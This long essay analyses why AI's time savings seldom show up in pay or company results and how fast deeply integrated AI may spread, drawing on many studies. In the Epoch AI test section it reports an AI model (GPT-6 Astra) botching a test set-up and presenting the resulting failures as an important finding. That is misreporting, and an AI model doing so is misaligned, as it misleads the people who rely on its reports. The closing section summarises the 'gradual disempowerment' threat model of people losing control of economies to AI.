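Statistics Denmark can link people's answers about chatbots to their pay records, so researchers there can trace saved time further than a survey of executives allows. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had changed what many Danes did at work, but not their earnings or hours. The 3% average time saving mentioned earlier comes from the first version of this study.

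### Where the saved time went in Denmark

At the end of 2023 and again a year later, the two economists surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people answered each time, and the later round covered 7,000 workplaces. The economists then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

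By December 2024 the difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, bought company versions and trained their staff also showed no difference from other workplaces in how their employment or wage bills changed. These estimates are slightly less precise than those in the first version of the study, which ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025), but the conclusion is the same.

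The study would have detected a rise in pay that matched the 3% of time saved. But if employers had passed on only half of the gain, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which the study could have missed. The researchers also couldn't test whether employers made more money, because they had firms' financial records only up to 2022. The study covers chatbots in 2024, including customised ones, but not the agents that have spread since.

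Most of the saved time went back into work, so extra breaks and leisure can't explain much of why the savings seldom show up in company results. Among users, 85% said they spent some of the saved time on other tasks and about 30% did more of the same task, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

Some of the extra work existed only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, roughly twice the share in other workplaces. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved checking quality or compliance and 26% fitting chatbots into the workplace. Chatbots also created extra work for one in ten of the teachers who had never used one, mostly from dealing with pupils who had.

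Even useful spare time is hard for a firm to turn into money when it comes in small pieces. In a firm of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, a 3% saving adds up to three full-time jobs, but each person saves only 72 minutes a week, too little to eliminate any one person's job. The firm can take on more work, if customers want it, or leave three jobs empty when people quit. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people described few layoffs but less hiring, which fits the second option. That saving is hard to see in a company's accounts because they don't record the people it would otherwise have hired.

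### The steps that stay slow

A simple formula gives the largest gain that a faster task can bring to a whole job. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The speedup for a whole job is its old time divided by its new time. Suppose a tender document takes ten hours, three of which are drafting. If AI doubles the speed of drafting, those three hours become one and a half, and the whole job takes eight and a half hours, which is 1.18 times as fast. Even if drafting took no time, the job would take seven hours, so it could never be more than 1.43 times as fast.

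The same calculation works for a whole country. According to the survey figures given earlier, American workers use AI for tasks that would take about 8% of their time without it. Even if AI finished those tasks instantly, their work as a whole would be only about 9% faster. Better models can raise that limit only if people use them for more of their work.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that a person who finishes one step early can start the next, because in most firms someone else does the next step. If a team of clerks drafts 60 decision letters a day and its supervisor can approve only 60, doubling the clerks' speed leaves another 60 letters a day waiting for approval. The firm still sends out 60 a day until someone moves from drafting to approving.

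Software firms seem to have run into this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from an engineering analytics platform to follow 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks they completed, counted when the code went live, did not rise significantly.

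Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, which suggests that reviewers were getting worse code as well as more of it. The estimate doesn't rule out a rise of up to 12% in completed tasks, so perhaps half of the gain in pull requests turned into completed tasks. The tasks don't seem to have grown, so a change in their size probably isn't hiding an increase in output.

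Demirer and colleagues, whose GitHub study found 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, estimate how easily AI can replace human effort in making software. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which means roughly that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, developers would use only about 2.5% more AI for each hour of human effort. With an elasticity that low, human effort still limits output, however cheap it becomes to produce code.

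They also looked at four big app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but none in total usage. The bottleneck here is outside the firm, because people have only so many hours for apps. A new budgeting app may succeed mostly by taking users from an old one, which helps its developer but may not help the industry as a whole.

A randomised trial in another field found a similar gap between starting and finishing projects. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers received free access to Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so more papers may still follow. The two groups' use of AI also differed only modestly. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis,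 compared with 35% of the control group.

### Checking AI's work

Estimates of time saved often leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. From 100,000 conversations, Anthropic estimated that tasks take an average of about 1.4 hours without AI and that Claude cuts this by 80%, or about 67 minutes. The estimate doesn't include checking done after people leave the chat. If that takes half an hour, the saving drops to 37 minutes, or 44% of the original time.

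Checking adds a term to the formula's denominator. If drafting the tender takes an hour and a half less but someone spends that time checking the figures, the job still takes ten hours.

The person who checks the work may also earn more than the person who saved the time. Suppose a junior analyst finishes a report two hours sooner, and her manager, who earns twice as much, needs an extra hour to check it for mistakes. A survey of analysts would record two hours saved, but the firm would have saved no money. This probably matters most for difficult work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Claude brings the largest gains on complex tasks, which also need the most human oversight.

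### Why it helps to automate neighbouring steps

If checking AI's work takes a lot of time, a firm gains by checking less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model around this idea in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In it, production is a sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

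One example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps as one chain, and the data scientist would check only the draft.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each of the three middle steps takes an hour by hand, and each check takes 20 minutes. When a check fails, the AI tries again and the person checks again. The table shows the average time the person spends, ignoring the AI's running time and assuming checks catch every mistake.

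| Chance that AI gets each step right | A check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 60% | 100 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |

Checking every step works better with an unreliable model, because a chain fails if any step fails. Above about 58% reliability, the chain saves more time, and the gap grows quickly. As reliability rises from 60% to 90%, a firm that checks every step saves 33 minutes, while a firm that uses the chain saves about 65.

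The model also implies that a firm should sometimes give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist could do the analysis by hand in 15 minutes, which is less than it takes to check the AI's attempt. Doing it by hand would split the chain of AI steps in two, and she would have to check the AI's work on each side. At 90% reliability, the three steps would then take her 59 minutes instead of 27.

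A general chatbot usually handles one step at a time, so a person has to paste in the data, check the answer and carry it to the next program. Connecting AI to a firm's files and software can remove this work between steps, but the gain is small if the connection covers only one step. If an insurer's AI can read claim forms but can't look up the policy, a clerk still has to link the two steps. This helps explain why connecting AI to one more tool can bring very little or a great deal. An off-the-shelf agent can also run the whole sequence, without a custom-built system, if it has access to everything the steps need.

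Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the idea by combining records of what people used Claude for with descriptions of the order in which work is done. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict. AI did fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps were scattered through a process, even when they made up the same share of the process. These patterns show what people use AI for, not what firms gain from longer chains of AI steps. For whole occupations, a language model had to infer the order of the tasks, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

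The weakest assumption is that one check at the end takes no longer than a check of the last step alone. That may be true for code that has to pass a set of tests, but it seems doubtful for a report whose figures an AI looked up, because a careful reader would want to see where they came from. If the final check took 60 minutes instead of 20, the chain would take 82 minutes at 90% reliability, and checking every step would be quicker. A quick look at the finished report would miss mistakes like the made-up data described earlier, which researchers found in some agents' work.

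The model resembles Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, about 60% of products have no defects. Using AI to perfect one step raises that to only 63%.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied this theory to AI, paying more attention to how workers use the time they save. If the worker in the same example spends her free time on the other nine steps and gets each of them right 97% of the time, 76% of products are sound. Most of that improvement comes from steps the AI didn't do, so it wouldn't be included in a count of minutes saved. The Danish workers who spent their spare time on other tasks may have produced some gains of this kind, but pay records wouldn't show them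 unless employers rewarded the workers.

### Paying first and gaining later

Firms often have to spend a lot of staff time training people, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures before they benefit from a new technology. Economists call this work complementary investment. Accountants mostly record it as an ordinary cost, even though it builds something the firm will use for years. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the result as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its old level.

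Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year. The firm takes five of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its order system. Output falls to 95 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. Nobody has become less productive, but the statistics don't count the new system as output. If the system then lets everyone produce 10% more, output rises to 110, which is 16% more than the year before. That overstates the improvement, because the previous year's output figure didn't include the work on the system.

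Some evidence fits this account. Many of the new tasks in Denmark involved checking AI and fitting it into the workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some organisations may be at the bottom of the curve. In Anthropic's interviews, the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues also cite a recent experiment that gave startups the same tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. They count it as evidence that technology brings benefits mainly when the organisation changes with it.

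The J-curve is a convenient explanation for anyone selling AI, because a firm sees costs first whether it is investing wisely or wasting its money. It also fits the typical firm badly, since the median small firm in the survey of finance executives planned to spend about $30 per employee a month on AI, far too little to cause a visible dip. A simpler explanation for most firms, based on the formula, is that AI has sped up only a small part of the work. The J-curve is more plausible for the minority that have started rebuilding whole processes.

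Gains might also come late because work is done in chains of steps, even if there is no hidden investment. As the table shows, a model can improve a good deal before it becomes worthwhile to remove the checks between steps. Once the model passes that threshold, the firm can reorganise several steps at once, and productivity may jump.

### What limits output inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than almost any other company in building its work around AI. In October it published a study of its own staff, for which Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, usage logs, calendars and measures of output, and interviewed 17 employees. The ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, mentioned earlier, counts only agents that employees direct. According to 华尔街见闻, it leaves out groups of agents that run entirely on their own.

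At this company, the gains did show up in output. Engineers' code commits rose fivefold in six months, and the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they took up new AI tools, so the increase doesn't come only from hiring better people.

These measures still aren't company results. The GitHub study found that commits can multiply without an equal rise in finished software. The sales figure is even harder to interpret because Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly at the time, and when demand is that strong, salespeople will close more deals with or without agents.

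People have become the bottleneck in work with AI agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human. At that ratio, an infinitely fast model would make those sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while doubling the speed of human replies would make them 1.67 times as fast.

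People can't reply much faster if they try to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates that one person reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their own agents in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that text is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but someone still has to decide which parts matter.

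Employees have responded by managing their agents instead of reading everything the agents write. Some have built agents that sort other agents' requests or review their work. The share of Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as emergencies. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, although some of the increase comes from the company's growth.

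Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer costs very little, unlike an employee who does the same. The waiting is a loss only if the agent's next task is worth doing, and a company with thousands of agents could easily have more agents than such tasks.

### How far can one AI company stand for others?

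Anthropic published the study about a month before it sold shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned its motives and framing. A fivefold rise in code is good advertising for Claude Code. That number calls for more caution than the finding about human attention, since customers would presumably prefer to hear that agents need little supervision.

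The company's circumstances are also unusual. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools. OpenAI's workers are in a similar position. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model mattered, people would use Codex in much the same way everywhere it was available. The large differences they found suggest that access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing work matter too, though people who choose to work at an AI company would probably use more AI anywhere.

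Anthropic has also changed its habits to suit its agents, which schedule meetings and read Slack, the company's messaging system. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company discourages work in private messages and unrecorded meetings, where agents can't see it. A hospital or a law firm can't make its conversations that open without breaking its duty of confidentiality, so it would have to build permission systems that Anthropic largely doesn't need.

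Growth may be the most important difference. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so it could find new work for people whose tasks had disappeared. For example, one team went from writing short texts for its website to writing prompts and tests for Claude. The company could also use the extra output because demand for its products was rising fast. About a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, but the workforce still grew.

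The limit on human attention probably applies to any firm that uses agents heavily, and may be tighter where mistakes are harder to detect than in code. The gains in output are less likely to carry over to other kinds of work. If a land registry processed each transfer in half the time, people wouldn't sell twice as many houses. The registry could shorten its waiting times or employ fewer clerks, but the shorter waits would benefit house buyers without appearing in its accounts.

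## How fast will deeply integrated AI spread?

People who expect automation to be slow often start from how people use AI today. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most of the value of AI so far has come from general chat.
2. Getting much more value requires deep integration, and integration requires organisations to change how they work.
3. Organisations change slowly.
4. Better models don't remove the need for that change.

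If all four claims hold, deeply integrated AI will take decades to spread, however quickly the models improve. The argument could still hold if chat matters less than people think, but it would fail if agents could do most of the integration themselves.

### Why present use is a weak guide to speed

Whether most of AI's value comes from chat depends on how we measure it. Chat looks strongest on benefit to users, while agents look strongest on the amount of text produced in organisations.

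Even if chat were clearly more valuable than deep integration now, we could infer little from that about how fast deep integration will spread, because a technology that takes two years to spread and one that takes fifty both start with a small share. In 1995 the fax machine was more useful to most offices than the web, and nobody could have worked out from that how offices would communicate in 2005.

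Chat may speed up integration. Anthropic says early users of Claude helped bring it into their workplaces. A claims handler who has used a chatbot for two years also has a fair idea of what it gets wrong, so her employer has less to teach her.

### The case for decades

"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow diffusion. It divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in slides of the same name from a World Bank conference. The first stage is a new method, such as a large language model. The second is a product built on it, such as a code editor. The third is early adoption, as when people use the editor to build simple apps. The fourth is adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology, for instance by tailoring all their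 software to themselves. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after the first of these came out, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

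That example also shows that some barriers can disappear quickly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, chose the model for the user, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its first two months. It now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, although they would fairly reply that user counts don't measure diffusion.

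Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on barriers outside the technology. Air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the steps that matter. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can cancel out the gain. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a dispute write twice as many motions, the clients pay for more reading and the case doesn't end any sooner.

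Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about the whole thesis, so it would be a mistake to treat the midpoint between their timetable and a fast one as the safe estimate.

Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure had risen to 6.3%, nearly double the top of that range. That is quick growth for a workplace technology, but more than nine in ten work hours still don't involve generative AI.

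### What electrification took

The usual historical evidence that organisations change slowly is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

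In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order of the work instead of packed near the power source. But owners whose old buildings were still sound had little reason to replace them.

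An office that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is somewhat like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. The benefits of steam also came slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) describes, found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt's engine came into use. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to affect the whole economy much, and the full benefit required workers to move into factories.

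Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, conclude that generative AI is a general-purpose technology and can also speed up research. They call this encouraging for productivity but note that economies have usually taken a long time to integrate such technologies.

These cases support the claim that firms have to reorganise before they see large gains, but they are a poorer guide to how long reorganising takes. Electrification had to wait for power stations, cables, cheaper motors and the retirement of buildings that could stand for decades. Firms can get AI through their existing internet connections, and much of what they must rebuild is software, documents and permissions.

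David also observed that the first factories to adopt the new layout were often in fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway. Similarly, a new insurer that builds its claims department around AI agents doesn't have to replace old procedures. If such firms take customers from established ones, an industry can change faster than its typical firm does. This happens more slowly with hospitals and banks, because new entrants need a licence before they can compete.

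### How far firms have got

At the start of May 2026, 19.8% of American firms were using AI in at least one business function, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees, 39.7% in the information sector, and around 14% in retail. Since December, use had risen only among firms with at least 20 employees.

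The office company WeWork analyzed later rounds and put the national rate at 21.7% in July, up from 17.7% in January, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

Firms have been good at predicting these increases. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of them planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that about the same share were using it by the end of June. A year later, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reported that firms expected use to reach 22% within six months, and July's rate was very close to that. In the survey rounds up to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, so most firms weren't planning a rush. But these forecasts look only six months ahead, and firms can't plan for products that don't exist yet.

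Some apparent jumps in adoption come from changes in measurement rather than growth. The official rate of business AI adoption rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, but the EIG, a research group, points out that the Census Bureau had widened its question in between. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the rate at 46.6% based on business spending records, but Ramp is a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American firms.

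Counting people instead of firms also gives a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms had adopted AI. Part of the gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. Employees' unapproved use of AI may explain some of the rest.

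In the European Union, AI use among firms with ten or more employees rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). It had barely changed between 2021 and 2023, so growth sped up sharply once generative AI became widely available.

AI use varies widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy, and the Bulgarian figure is under 9%. Firms in all three countries can buy much the same models, so size, industry, skills and management must account for most of the difference. This supports the slow view.

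None of these rates measures deep integration. Among the American firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. The 43% that used it in four or more functions make up about 8% of all firms, since only 18% of firms had adopted AI. Even that 8% could include firms without deep integration, because a firm would count if four of its departments each had a few chatbot subscriptions.

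### Acemoglu's multiplication

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu converted expectations of slow, partial adoption into a forecast of growth. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" he estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. The calculation multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work:

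19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The 19.9% is the share of work, weighted by pay, that AI could affect. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within the decade, which reduces the affected share to 4.6%. He put the average saving in labour costs at 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was 14.4%.

The calculation is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs are based on the AI of 2023 and earlier. The 27% is the average of the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found among customer-support staff. The 23% came from a study of where computer vision would be cheaper than paying people to inspect things. Acemoglu also left out new products and scientific discoveries.

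Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain over the decade depends heavily on how widely AI spreads. If firms used AI for all of the exposed work, with the same saving per task, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI also cut labour costs on those tasks by 80%, the gain would be about 8.5%, even without any increase in the range of work AI can do. Answers from finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues imply a gain of 0.6% in 2025 alone. That figure is for output per worker and relies on the executives' own estimates, so it doesn't refute Acemoglu, but it suggests that 0.66% for the whole decade is too low.

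### If the agent does the integrating

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the fast view in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected AI companies to produce a "drop-in remote worker", perhaps by around 2027. This agent would join a company like a new employee, read the internal documents, message colleagues, use the same software and work on a project for weeks.

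Aschenbrenner argues that the value of AI could stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. A weak model needs a lot of custom software to be useful, so a firm might spend two years fitting it into a process. If a drop-in AI worker arrived during those two years, the firm could abandon the project and put the new agent to work almost at once. Years of disappointing returns are expected under this view, so it is hard to test before the rise.

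At the logistics company that automated its repair invoices, a good agent could now do much of the work of sorting the invoice templates and programming the system. It could also interview the experts who explained the system's mistakes, although they would still have to find time to answer. It couldn't decide who is responsible when the system pays a fraudulent invoice, or persuade the accounts department to trust the system.

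The hardest parts of the projects Pereira and colleagues studied were mostly change management, data quality and process redesign. An agent can clean data and draft a new process, but staff still have to agree to that process and managers have to enforce it. Better models therefore seem to remove only part of the need for organisational change. They can make the technical part of integration cheap, which would be enough for many firms to start projects they now consider too expensive. They help much less with law, liability and disagreements over who does what.

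Evidence from inside the AI companies supports both fast and slow spread. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff switched rapidly to Codex, which shows that a department can change quickly when it has good tools, training and encouragement. But the uneven use that Johnston and colleagues found elsewhere shows that access to the same models isn't enough. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to help fit AI into their operations. If agents take over this integration work, AI companies should need fewer of these engineers for each new customer.

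In "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D", published by Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, while ordinary jobs account for most of what employers pay for. Many forecasts instead assume that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up science. Erdil and Barnett add that research takes a wide range of skills, such as running experiments and coordinating with other people, so by the time AI could replace researchers completely, it could replace workers in many other jobs too.

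If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI companies and their customers have a strong incentive to overcome the obstacles to integration. American employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages. If agents could do even 5% of that work, it would be worth over $500 billion a year, enough to pay for many engineers and trainers. But the argument is stronger evidence of where the value lies than of when it will arrive. Air traffic control has had a strong incentive to modernise for decades and has still been slow to do so. Erdil and Barnett also later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the value looking large.

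### A test on one organisation's own work

A drop-in worker would have to finish ordinary tasks to an acceptable standard without much help. To test for this, Epoch AI has been giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the context they needed and use tools. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it expects of employees, and a score of 100% meant that it would be happy to automate the task.

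In the October 2026 round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, and finding the error would have required checking the set-up.

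Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in the November round, which included newer models, none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A firm that chose between them by benchmarks alone would have missed this difference.

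It can be hard to tell from scores like these how close a model is to being useful on its own. If a model scores 65%, someone who knows the job still has to read everything and fix it. Once a model reliably passes the threshold, that person can hand the task over and save nearly all of their time instead of part of it. This may be why steady progress on benchmarks has had little visible effect on the economy.

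The finding that no model passed any task understates what the models can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task that models master, the models will always fail what remains. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his own job to the models, and they failed all of his tasks. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

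Firms may also accept work that Epoch AI would reject. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. A small shop that once paid a designer $150 for a poster may accept a slightly cluttered AI-made one that costs almost nothing. Much of this substitution doesn't require deep integration.

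### What Claude's users expect

Anthropic asked Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and how much it would be able to do a year from now. Respondents chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of their use in May and June 2026.

Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks the following year than at present, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them by then. People in occupations where AI can already do a lot expected about the same increase as people in occupations where it can do little. Anthropic gives the example of a software engineer and a construction manager who expect similar progress in their own fields.

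These are expectations about what AI will be able to do, and employers can leave a capable system unused for years. Respondents already believed that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic sees people in their occupations giving to Claude. Slow adoption may explain part of that gap. Anthropic offers another explanation, that not everyone does every task in an occupation and that its survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot.

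Generalising from this sample is risky because computing and mathematical workers were as over-represented as they are in Claude's use generally, and Anthropic left out people who rarely used Claude. The people who handed over the most work expected the most from AI, perhaps because they had seen what it could do or were already enthusiasts. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work did. The experienced respondents often said that AI lacked judgment and knowledge of the situation. If they are right, the work of the people who know an organisation best will be the hardest for AI to take over, and an agent would need those people's knowledge to integrate itself.

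### An S-shaped curve in numbers

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only reluctant people are left. In the simplest version, the odds of using the technology (the share of people who use it divided by the share who don't) double at regular intervals. The odds are 1 when 50% of people use it and 9 when 90% do.

In June 2026, 17.3% of active users in organisations used Codex, which is odds of 0.173 / 0.827, or about 0.21. Reaching 90% would mean odds of 9, about 43 times as high, which takes about 5.4 doublings.

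| Odds double every | Similar pace in the past | 50% after | 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | | 7 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | | 2.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 17 months | Firms' use of AI in the US and EU since 2023–24 | 3.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 4.7 years | Electric motors in American factories, 1899 to about 1919 | 11 years | 26 years |

Official statistics agree surprisingly well with the 17-month doubling time. The European figures imply that the share of firms using AI doubled every 16 months between 2023 and 2025. The old American survey question gives a doubling time of about 17 months up to September 2025, and the new one gives about 16 months over the first half of 2026. By this measure, AI is spreading through firms more than three times as fast as electric motors spread through factories, but still far too slowly to reach most firms within a year or two.

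Agents have recently spread much faster than that. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in five months, doubling roughly every two months. But during that time OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to its free and cheapest plans, which it can't do again.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because the pace can change, as it did in Europe after 2023, and growth may stop well short of 90% if many jobs have little use for an agent. The assumption will be easy to check in mid-December 2026. About 46% of organisational users should be on Codex by then if the odds have doubled every quarter since June, compared with about 23% if they double once a year.

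Having access to an agent is also far from deep integration. The 17.3% includes anyone who used Codex once in 28 days, even just to tidy a folder of receipts. Plugin use is a closer measure of integration, because plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and tools. At typical firms, only 9% of active users used a plugin in a given week. Reaching 90% would take 6.5 doublings, which is 20 months at the quarterly pace and over nine years at the pace of firms' AI use so far. Even a firm with every plugin running could still require a manager to approve each step.

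## When would risks from deeply integrated AI arrive?

If deeply integrated AI takes ten years to reach most organisations, the dangers that need wide adoption are also ten years away. A handful of AI companies could cause other dangers sooner, while most organisations still use only chatbots, and some harms come from chat itself.

### Risks that need AI in most institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people. A firm needs workers, who then have wages to spend, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, that dependence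 disappears. Deliberate steering also gets weaker, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

The closest existing case is the "rentier state", which funds itself from sources such as oil revenue and so has less need to care about its taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might behave similarly.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and they think remedies may only move the problem. For example, if a government shares AI profits with people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on its goodwill and have little to bargain with. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy is for, while in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food.

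There is little sign of these risks yet. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, Danish pay records show no effect from chatbots, and only 2% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey had cut staff because of AI. If agents spread no faster than AI has spread among firms so far, it will be years before most institutions depend on them.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They think the long path from development to deployment gives governments, firms and individuals time to adapt and many chances to act. For example, a health ministry that sees one hospital's automated triage go wrong can set rules before other hospitals buy the system. I expect the argument to hold for this kind of risk in most fields that regulators already watch closely.

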